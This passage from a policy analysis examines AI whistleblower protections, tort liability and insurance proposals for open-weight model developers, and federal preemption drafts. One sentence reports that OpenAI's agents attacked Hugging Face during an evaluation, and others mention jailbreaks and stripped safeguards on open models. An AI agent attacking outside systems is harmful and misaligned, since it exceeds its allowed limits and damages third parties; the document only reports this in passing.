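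The dispute was therefore partly among supporters of SB 53. Encode accepted a narrower clause to get a balanced bill, while The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy thought the clause had lost much of its value, and neither side was defending open models.

### Why business groups still objected

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected even to the narrower clause. In a joint letter on the 5 September text, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they complained that the bill "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for one industry. They said existing law already protected AI workers and, by tying protection to illegal acts, made it clear to everyone what was protected.

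The business groups' examples of existing law don't support their first claim. They cited section 6310 of California's Labor Code, which protects workers who complain about unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But an engineer who fears that a model could help a terrorist is not complaining about an unsafe workplace. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects whistleblowers who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. The groups said it also protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but that standard comes from the federal law for government employees.

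Some other industries already have their own whistleblower laws. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* cites nuclear and airline safety as examples. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways also cover contractors, but SB 53 does not.

The business groups' complaint about vagueness was stronger. They pointed out that researchers often disagree about whether an experiment is risky, so an employer may not know whether a report concerns a "specific and substantial danger". Experts do disagree more about AI risks than about, say, worn train brakes. An employer who dismisses someone for poor work soon after she files a report could face an expensive lawsuit over whether she reasonably believed there was such a danger.

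But the phrase already appears in federal and New York law, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying the federal standard have not required a catastrophe to occur before an employee may speak. Courts have not yet interpreted SB 53's newer definition of catastrophic risk.

Rosenberg and the business groups both thought employees would struggle to tell what the clause covered. She wanted to protect reports of a broader range of dangers, while the business groups wanted to protect only reports of legal violations. Their limit would be easier to apply, but it would leave out the lawful dangers the clause was meant to expose.

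Companies were divided. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits, and Anthropic, as a frontier developer, would have to comply with them. But it endorsed the bill after the whistleblower clause was narrowed, so its support doesn't show that it would have accepted the earlier version.

### A federal bill with sponsors in both parties

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Its cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

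The bill's first six endorsers supported it for different reasons. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition said insiders needed protection partly so they could protect investors. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, stressed national security, and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy wanted the government to have accurate information about dangers to public health and safety. The same clause could help both an investor deceived about an AI product and an official worried about biological weapons.

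Later in 2025, 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee was responsible for the bill. They argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the signers, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Type of organisation | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
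| Whistleblower support and anti-fraud | 5 | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
| Youth | 4 | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
| AI safety and AI policy | 3 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Digital rights and internet policy | 3 | Center for Democracy & Technology, Demand Progress, Public Knowledge |
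| Labour | 2 | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Technology watchdogs | 2 | Center for Humane Technology, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Others | 3 | CoFund, National Consumers League, National Decency Coalition |

AI safety groups make up a small part of this coalition. The three digital-rights and internet-policy groups are the most interesting signers, because none of them had registered support for SB 53. Public Knowledge had also joined EFF in opposing A.B. 412, California's copyright disclosure bill. Its example shows that an organisation can oppose a disclosure duty and still want to protect employees who disclose, although its opposition to the bill may have had more to do with copyright than with disclosure in general.

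Despite broad support, the bill stalled in the Senate. AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, records no action there after the bill was introduced. By June 2026 the bill had gained only one more cosponsor, a Democrat, and was still with the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself.

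### The defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress regards the bill as one it must pass, so senators often attach measures that have stalled elsewhere. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

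They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors. But the original bill already covered contractors, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The defence bill soon became more partisan than the amendment, for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats voting against it in protest at President Trump's war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a contentious voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate.

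In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The full Senate had apparently not passed its own version, so the amendment had probably not had a floor vote. Negotiators could still add it to the final text.

Lawmakers had not settled that text by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that senators still wanted to add limits on selling advanced chips to China. There is no sign yet that negotiators have accepted or rejected the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither the amendment nor the original bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

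The next Congress may be more interested in AI safety. In November the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed California's SB 53, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The group hoped consumer protection would get more attention once Democrats took the majority in January. So an opponent of SB 53 wants federal rules of some kind, though this is not an endorsement of whistleblower protection.

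### The missing open-source groups

EFF, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance did not sign the letter to Cassidy, nor were they among the federal bill's first endorsers. They seem to have taken no public position on the bill or on SB 53's whistleblower clause. EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face also did not mention SB 1047's whistleblower protections in their letters. They have had several chances to object to such measures, so they probably don't secretly oppose them, but their silence doesn't show that they would work to support them.

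Support for SB 53's whistleblower clause from open-source groups such as Mozilla would have been weak evidence of which rules they would accept for themselves. The clause binds only frontier developers, so Mozilla could have endorsed it without taking on any duty towards its own staff. Most of the burden falls on large companies whose leading models are closed.

The federal bill is a better test because it would apply to any business engaged in commerce, including Hugging Face. A company that endorsed it would be supporting a law that exposed it to lawsuits from its own employees and contractors. The cost would still be modest for an employer that did not retaliate, and much smaller than the cost of proving that strangers could not misuse its models.

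A developer's view of open weights is a poor guide to how it treats employees who speak out. A company can publish a model's weights and still want to keep its internal warnings, test results and business dealings secret. Meta has published the weights of some of its most capable models, but the San Francisco Public Press, citing The Washington Post, describes the company's aggressive legal tactics against employees who accused it of profiting from political propaganda and courting the Chinese government.

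## Is liability after harm easier to accept than a licence?

Unlike a licence, liability lets a developer publish a model without asking permission first, and a developer whose model never hurts anyone never pays damages. Open-source critics might prefer liability for that reason, but a lawsuit over a stranger's misuse of a downloaded copy would hold the developer responsible for someone it could not control, which was their main complaint about SB 1047. How acceptable they find liability depends on what the victim has to prove.

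### What a victim has to prove

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. It varies by country and by American state, but the main rules are similar.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | How a developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm | It was careful, nobody could have foreseen the harm, or a criminal's act was the real cause |
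| Product liability | The product had a defect when it left the developer, and the defect caused the harm | The model is not a product, no safer design existed, or somebody changed it later |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The developer carried on such an activity, and its danger caused the harm | The activity is not abnormally dangerous, or something else caused the harm |

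Proving negligence against an AI developer is difficult because nobody has settled what reasonable care means. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a defence from English law under which a professional is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of her peers accepts. Open-weight developers have no such practice to follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. As a result, even careful developers can't be sure they have done enough, and victims can't easily show that a developer was careless.

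Product liability depends first on whether a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerned a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide, the court let a product claim proceed because it was about the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling doesn't settle whether open models are products, because a file of weights that a programmer downloads and builds into something else is less like an ordinary consumer product than a finished app is.

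Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The tiger's owner has to pay for a bitten hand even if the cage was a good one. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

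Under any of these rules, a victim of a modified open model must connect the harm to the original developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer could argue that a user who jailbreaks its model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. This argument is weaker for an open-weight developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, so the developer can hardly claim that it could not foresee the same happening to its own model.

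### The arithmetic of reasonable care

Some courts and scholars consider a developer negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Not everyone accepts the formula, and nobody knows the true figures for AI, but invented ones can illustrate how differently the formula applies to open and closed developers.

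Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million.

| Developer | Precaution | Cost | Chance of the attack | Expected loss avoided | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Monitor accounts and ban attackers | $3 million | 1% to 0.2% | $8 million | Yes |
| Closed | Patch a jailbreak found later | $1 million | 0.7% to 0.2% | $5 million | Yes |
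| Open | Remove hacking material from the training data | $4 million | 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | Yes |
| Open | Add refusals that anyone can train away | $1 million | 0.5% to 0.45% | $0.5 million | No |
| Open | Keep the weights private and sell monitored access | $200 million in lost benefits | 0.5% to 0.1% | $4 million | No |

A closed developer's duty continues for as long as it runs the model, but an open developer has almost no duty after release because it can no longer monitor users or patch their copies. The test therefore mostly covers what an open developer does before release, which is also when a licence would apply.

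In this example the open developer may publish if it filters its training data first, but the answer depends on the size of the possible loss. Keeping the weights private costs $200 million and lowers the chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once the potential loss exceeds $50 billion. A pandemic would cost far more than that. Under the formula, the developer of a model that could really help somebody start one should not release the weights, even if no official had forbidden it.

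Current law may not make developers liable for choosing to release a model openly. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil writes that declining to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution under existing doctrine. But a victim could answer that selling monitored access is a safer way to deploy the same model. Courts have not yet decided whether they may review the choice of open release or must treat it as part of what an open model is.

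The calculation also depends on what else attackers can get. If a rival's open model would give them nearly the same help, keeping this one private might lower the chance of an attack by only 0.05 percentage points, and even a $50 billion loss would not justify giving up $200 million. Defenders of open release already make this marginal-risk argument, and courts can consider it in negligence cases because they ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. Its weakness is that every developer can point to the others, so several releases together could create a danger for which no single release seems responsible.

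*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives another reason to keep the probabilities modest. According to the paper, misuse of the largest open models will probably come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes resources and expertise. That reduces the number of likely attackers but not the damage each could do.

### The case that liability respects openness

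The argument for liability is that it lets a university laboratory publish a harmless model without filing a form, waiting for an official or guessing which capabilities a regulator will object to next year. If a model causes harm, the people who profited from it pay, instead of its victims. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

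A developer also usually knows more about its model than a legislator. If it expects to pay for harm the model causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge, whereas a rule that lists required tests gives it a reason to pass them. Liability should therefore appeal to people who worry that regulators will write today's mistaken assumptions into law.

A common objection to liability is its effect on small developers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would put them at a disadvantage and that AI's norms are too new for courts to apply existing tort law sensibly. Weil (2025) defended liability against Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's point about norms has some force, because reasonable care is usually measured against what other careful people do. Strict liability would avoid that difficulty, but it would make careful developers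 pay damages too.

### Weil's proposal for disasters nobody could pay for

Compensation alone can't deter the worst disasters. A company that caused $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt long before it had fully compensated its victims, and no insurer could cover the rest. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A company that expects to pay only what courts can collect therefore takes too much risk.

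Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. After a smaller, related accident, the developer would also pay for the risk of catastrophe it had taken. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1 in 20 chance of a related accident that does $10 million of damage. A court hearing the smaller case would have to add $2 billion in punitive damages, because a 5% chance of paying $2 billion is an expected cost of $100 million.

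Weil would adjust the award according to how closely the two dangers are connected. If the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also help prevent the disaster, the award should be large. If that fix would only hide the warning signs, a large award would do harm, because companies would learn only to avoid embarrassing accidents.

He acknowledges that American law normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and that courts have never calculated them from disasters that did not happen. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. He also conceded, in reply to readers of his summary, that the framework would work poorly if companies expected few warning accidents before a catastrophe.

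*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. This worry is serious because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. The paper also argues that the signal from such awards is probably too indirect to make anyone more careful. It proposes instead that the government insure extreme risks and charge developers according to how much risk they create.

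These exchanges barely address a further problem for open-weight developers. A closed developer can withdraw or repair its model after a first accident, but copies of an open model stay in use and could cause more accidents. Unless courts took into account what the developer had already paid, it might have to pay for the same risk of catastrophe each time.

### When compulsory insurance becomes a licence

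The threat of a lawsuit deters only developers with assets to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether even frontier companies would be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages they owed. A non-profit that publishes models, or a startup with one product, could pay much less than Google. So liability alone is weakest against some of the open developers that would most worry a safety advocate.

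The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Weil proposes that the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and says explicitly that a company could train or deploy a model only after persuading an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. This is a private licence. It has advantages over a state licence, since insurers compete, risk their own money and usually quote a price instead of refusing outright. But a developer that can't get cover still can't publish its model.

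An earlier proposal, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), applied the idea only to weights. It would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes after their weights got out, whether through publication or theft. Developers would need insurance, with severe criminal penalties for going without. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. That exception is important for small open models, but somebody would still have to convince an insurer that it applied.

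*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes treating frontier developers like nuclear plant operators after critical AI incidents. In many countries, the law makes the plant's operator alone liable for an accident, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit. The scheme would suit startups that build on open models, because victims could not sue them. It would be the worst arrangement for a company that publishes weights, because the company would be liable for critical incidents caused by any of those startups.

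Not all safety advocates want strict liability. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* criticises the enthusiasm for it among people worried about catastrophe. The paper also reports that the Legal Priorities Project, since renamed the Institute for Law & AI, had recommended strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced weights. Open-source groups would be very unlikely to accept such a rule.

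### How open developers reply

Open developers first reply that they cannot control what strangers do with their models, as critics of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also argued. Liability adds a practical problem, because insurers lack evidence about how open models are used. An insurer can inspect a closed developer's logs and adjust the premium, but nobody has complete logs after an open release. The insurer has to set a premium that covers the worst thing anyone might do with the model over its lifetime, or decline to insure it.

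Disclaimers are the second concern. CCIA's argument for them in New York is stronger for disputes between a developer and its users than for harm to outsiders. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot has not agreed to the licence of the model inside it, so the licence's disclaimer would not normally stop her from suing.

Being sued can cost a volunteer her savings even if she wins after three years of litigation, whereas a large company can absorb a few weak lawsuits. Federal law protects many volunteers at non-profit organisations from suits over ordinary carelessness, but it doesn't protect the organisation itself and does little for strangers who collaborate online without forming one.

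Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect as a ban, at least on cautious developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says lawmakers in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont sought to make frontier developers liable for misuse or modification by others, and describes these efforts as part of a trend that would chill open development. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* predicts that open-source communities "will retreat" if a Senate draft with a duty of care and product liability becomes law. Both are forecasts by opponents, and neither counts developers who have withheld a model for fear of a lawsuit.

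Two legal scholars oppose special treatment for open developers. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such treatment to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Courts have largely abandoned it, so a hospital can be liable for a botched operation even if it treated the patient for free. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

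They are right that generosity doesn't excuse carelessness. But as the arithmetic above shows, the same standard can impose different duties, because a developer that can monitor must do so, while one that can't is excused. It is harder to agree on whether choosing to give up that ability is itself careless. Choi's hospital controls its operating theatre throughout, whereas an open developer has deliberately given up control of its model.

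### Ways to shield open developers

Legislators have several ways to limit an open developer's exposure, and they protect different people.

One option is to end the developer's responsibility when somebody else substantially modifies the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that policymakers could clarify how tort law treats companies that build on other people's models, instead of imposing new regulations on either party. It notes that a contract between the two can decide who bears the risk. An open licence can settle only part of this, since the developer often does not know who has accepted it. The definition of "substantial" matters even more, because if it requires an expensive training run, it will not cover the cheap removal of safeguards that causes most of the worry.

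The European Union instead exempts some open software altogether. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the directive leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive fully covers open-weight models that are part of a commercial offering or a revenue-earning product. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer.

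This would protect a research group that gives its weights away, but a business that built a medical device on them would be responsible for the device. The position of a company such as Meta is less certain, because it publishes its weights for free as part of a commercial strategy, and courts will have to decide whether that is a commercial activity.

In December 2023 the Debian project, whose volunteers make a free operating system, voted to publish a statement on the directive and a companion cybersecurity law. The volunteers were mostly concerned with the cybersecurity law, but their main objection applies to both. They said that most free software projects cannot tell whether a piece of software is commercial, because they do not track who employs their contributors or who finances the work. The statement predates the current debate over open weights, and it shows that volunteers can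 still worry about whether an exemption written for open source covers them.

Another approach offers developers protection from liability in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose information about a model's training and specifications. An open-weight developer could easily meet that condition, since publishing documentation requires no control over users.

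But the shield would not protect a developer from lawsuits over a criminal who retrains its model, because the criminal is not a professional serving a client. NBC News reported that the bill concerned AI in professional work, such as medicine, law, engineering and finance, where the professional would remain responsible for the advice she gives. A developer worried about a doctor who relies on a mistaken answer would gain a good deal, though the bill offered no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

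California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have given developers a legal defence if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and later praised the drafting of SB 53, set out a similar design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His safe harbour would protect participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse. Companies would still be liable for their own use of a model and have the same duties under civil rights, consumer and environmental statutes. He also considered a weaker version in which the law would presume that a participating developer was not at fault but let a victim prove otherwise.

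Of these designs, Ball's most directly addresses what open developers say they fear, because it covers misuse by users. Whether open-weight models could qualify would depend on the private body's standards. None could if it required developers to monitor their users, but many could if it accepted careful testing before release. Participation would be voluntary, but a developer that did not join would face lawsuits that its certified competitors would avoid.

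Suppose a stranger strips the safeguards from an open model and uses it to injure someone. The designs would treat the model's publisher as follows.

| Design | Non-profit that gives its weights away | Company that publishes weights as part of its business |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility ends at substantial modification | Protected if stripping safeguards counts as substantial | The same |
| EU directive | Exempt | Liable if the model was defective and the defect caused the injury |
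| RISE Act | No protection, since no professional was involved | The same |
| Ball's framework | Protected if it took part and met the standards | The same |

The R Street Institute, which joined the campaign against the RAISE Act, has published another variant. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it would give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse. This implies that developers of high-risk models would get less protection. A safety advocate could accept that principle fairly easily, but the two sides would have to agree on which models are high-risk.

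No open-source group that wrote against SB 1047 is known to have campaigned for the RISE Act or SB 813. If the groups' main concern were lawsuits, these bills would have been worth supporting. The groups may have objected to other parts of the bills, or may not have expected either to pass.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much tougher bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The developer would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if it had taken "all possible care".

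The bill has no exemption for open or non-commercial developers and no minimum size. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or someone else's, which includes a student who posts a small model online. The bill covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical harm.

Its defence for modified products would rarely help an open-weight developer. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open licences authorise most changes in advance, and developers expect somebody to remove the safeguards. Even when a change qualifies, the defence covers only strict liability, and only for harm that the modification alone caused. The strict-liability clause also covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

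A person harmed by a modified model would still have to prove that the original model was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning one close enough for the law to count. For a claim of careless design, she would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A developer could reply that nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive determined retraining. That would be a good reply to a claim of careless design, but the bill doesn't clearly require an alternative design for a strict liability claim.

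Several other clauses fit open development badly:

- A developer could not use a contract or terms of use to limit its liability unreasonably, and people could sue over the forbidden term itself. The standard disclaimer in an open licence might be such a term.
- If a victim cannot make the developer answer, because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, she may recover from whoever deployed the model. An American startup that runs a Chinese open-weight model might have to pay for the Chinese developer's faults.
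- A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there. The condition is only paperwork, but it applies before release.
- The federal Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, no matter when the harm or the conduct occurred. A closed developer could withdraw an old model to limit its exposure, whereas an open one could not.

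The bill's supporters have mostly been thinking about other products. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* links the bill to parents' Senate testimony that chatbots had manipulated and abused their children. The Tech Justice Law Project endorsed it as a way for victims to hold AI companies accountable. Those cases usually concern finished apps that a company runs and can change quickly. These supporters would therefore lose little from an exemption for non-commercial releases or a defence that covered the removal of safeguards.

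Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance seem to have taken no public position on the bill. Their silence is weaker evidence of acceptance than their silence on SB 53, because the bill has not come close to passing and they had little reason to put effort into it. ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* lists no scheduled vote and no step after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025.

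### The House draft of October 2026

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Her announcement, as republished by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

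A rule making developers responsible for their own agents need not trouble open-source groups. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main platform for open models, in July, they were running in OpenAI's own evaluation. The rule would become a problem if "their agents" included agents that strangers build from downloaded weights. Legislators could avoid this by placing responsibility on whoever runs the agent and gives it access to other people's systems.

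Open-source groups do not seem to have responded to the draft yet, but they will probably have to. In September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing liability proposals for the new Congress.

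### Tools that other people misuse

EFF's long record on other technologies better indicates how it would judge such bills. It has generally argued that the law should punish people who misuse a tool rather than its maker. In *MGM v. Grokster*, a case about file-sharing software, EFF represented one of the software companies. It relied on an earlier ruling that protected makers of video recorders because the machines had lawful uses. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies in 2005, but on the ground that they had promoted their software for copyright infringement. EFF also defends Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

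Someone who follows this principle could still accept holding a developer liable for advertising its model to criminals or lying about its safeguards, but not for publishing a general-purpose model that some people foreseeably misuse, so she would reject the AI LEAD Act's standard. EFF doesn't oppose lawsuits as such. It argued against A.B. 412, the copyright disclosure bill, partly on the grounds that copyright owners could already sue.

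The principle is less convincing for some models than for video recorders. Copyright infringement costs money, and a court can usually find the infringer and make him pay at least part of it. A terrorist who causes thousands of deaths has no money to compensate anyone. LawAI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. It is bound to do too little in the worst cases if only the criminal is liable. EFF's approach leaves this gap in deterrence in order to keep toolmakers free, which a safety advocate who thinks that an open model might cause a pandemic will not accept.

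### Whether liability belongs in the same package

The critics' statements leave some room for liability. Mozilla and its co-signers wanted responsibility to depend on each party's ability to cause or prevent harm, which is close to the aim of negligence law. Mozilla's representative also argued for addressing harms as they arise, as lawsuits do. None of the community or digital-rights groups asked California or New York to abolish existing remedies, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve.

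Open-source critics may accept existing liability law without agreeing to expand it. Developers can disclose what they know and refrain from punishing whistleblowers whether or not their models are open, but new liability for strangers' misuse would fall hardest on open models. The versions that safety advocates find most effective include strict liability and compulsory insurance, which bring them closest to the licence that critics reject. Liability after harm is easier to accept than a licence only while it stays limited, and in that form it does little to prevent the catastrophes that most concern safety advocates.

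Liability can also weaken disclosure. A developer that publishes a candid assessment of its model's dangers gives future claimants evidence that it foresaw those dangers, so its lawyers will advise it to write less. The RISE Act tried to solve this by protecting candid developers from liability. A broad liability law without that protection would make disclosure rules and whistleblower protection less effective.

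AI safety advocates and open-source critics could agree on one narrow kind of liability, as they could on disclosure rules and whistleblower protection. A developer that hides a test result, lies about its safeguards or breaks a promise in its own safety framework has itself done something wrong, before anyone else uses the weights. Holding it liable for the resulting harm would not require it to control anyone else, and it could avoid the risk by telling the truth and keeping its promises. No open-source group has endorsed even this narrow liability in a bill, but none of the objections these groups have put on record apply to it.

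## What happens when disclosure rules come with the overriding of state laws?

California's and New York's disclosure laws don't limit what other states can do. In 2026, members of Congress proposed much the same duties, but their proposals would also override state laws. A group that likes the duties must decide whether they are worth losing state laws, including ones that no state has passed yet. Some of the proposals would also let the government block a model's release, so they are a second test of what open-source critics object to most.

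### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026). The order sent federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but those laws stay in force unless a judge or Congress overrides them. The White House later published recommendations for Congress. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns against preemption, these called for a ban on state AI laws and warned against new "open-ended" liability for harm to children.

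Congress had already rejected preemption twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to one to drop the proposed ten-year moratorium, and lawmakers later left a similar clause out of the annual defence bill.

EFF opposed both attempts. It argued that the moratorium would override existing protections and could freeze regulation for a decade, when Congress is already much slower than the states to react to new technology. In a letter about the defence bill, it asked lawmakers to oppose preemption of "stronger state AI laws" in future legislation too. The word "stronger" seems to leave room for a federal law at least as protective as the state laws it replaces.

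### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was a 269-page discussion draft, open for comment but not yet introduced as a bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's disclosure duties closely followed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with similar safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. But the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which would have spared a non-profit laboratory even the light duties it could face under SB 53. It was stricter on the largest companies, which a federally licensed auditor would have had to audit every six months. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

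The draft's whistleblower clause protected only employees who reported violations of federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a serious defect. State laws already protect such reports, and the clause didn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" state standards on both whistleblowers and transparency. If that meant overriding SB 53's whistleblower section, safety staff in California could have lost protection.

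The preemption clause would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It would have left in place laws of general application and laws about what happens after a model is deployed. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would override A.B. 2013, California's training-data law, as well as the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the sponsors' account contradicts this.

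It was unclear exactly how much further the clause reached. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that states could not. By the same reasoning, a state law against chatbots that encourage self-harm might count as a rule about development if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

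Open-weight models make the line between development and deployment even harder to draw. When a startup downloads and fine-tunes a model, the original developer has already deployed that model, but the startup has not yet deployed its own version. A state rule about such fine-tuning could fall on either side of the line.

### Groups that liked the duties and opposed the bill

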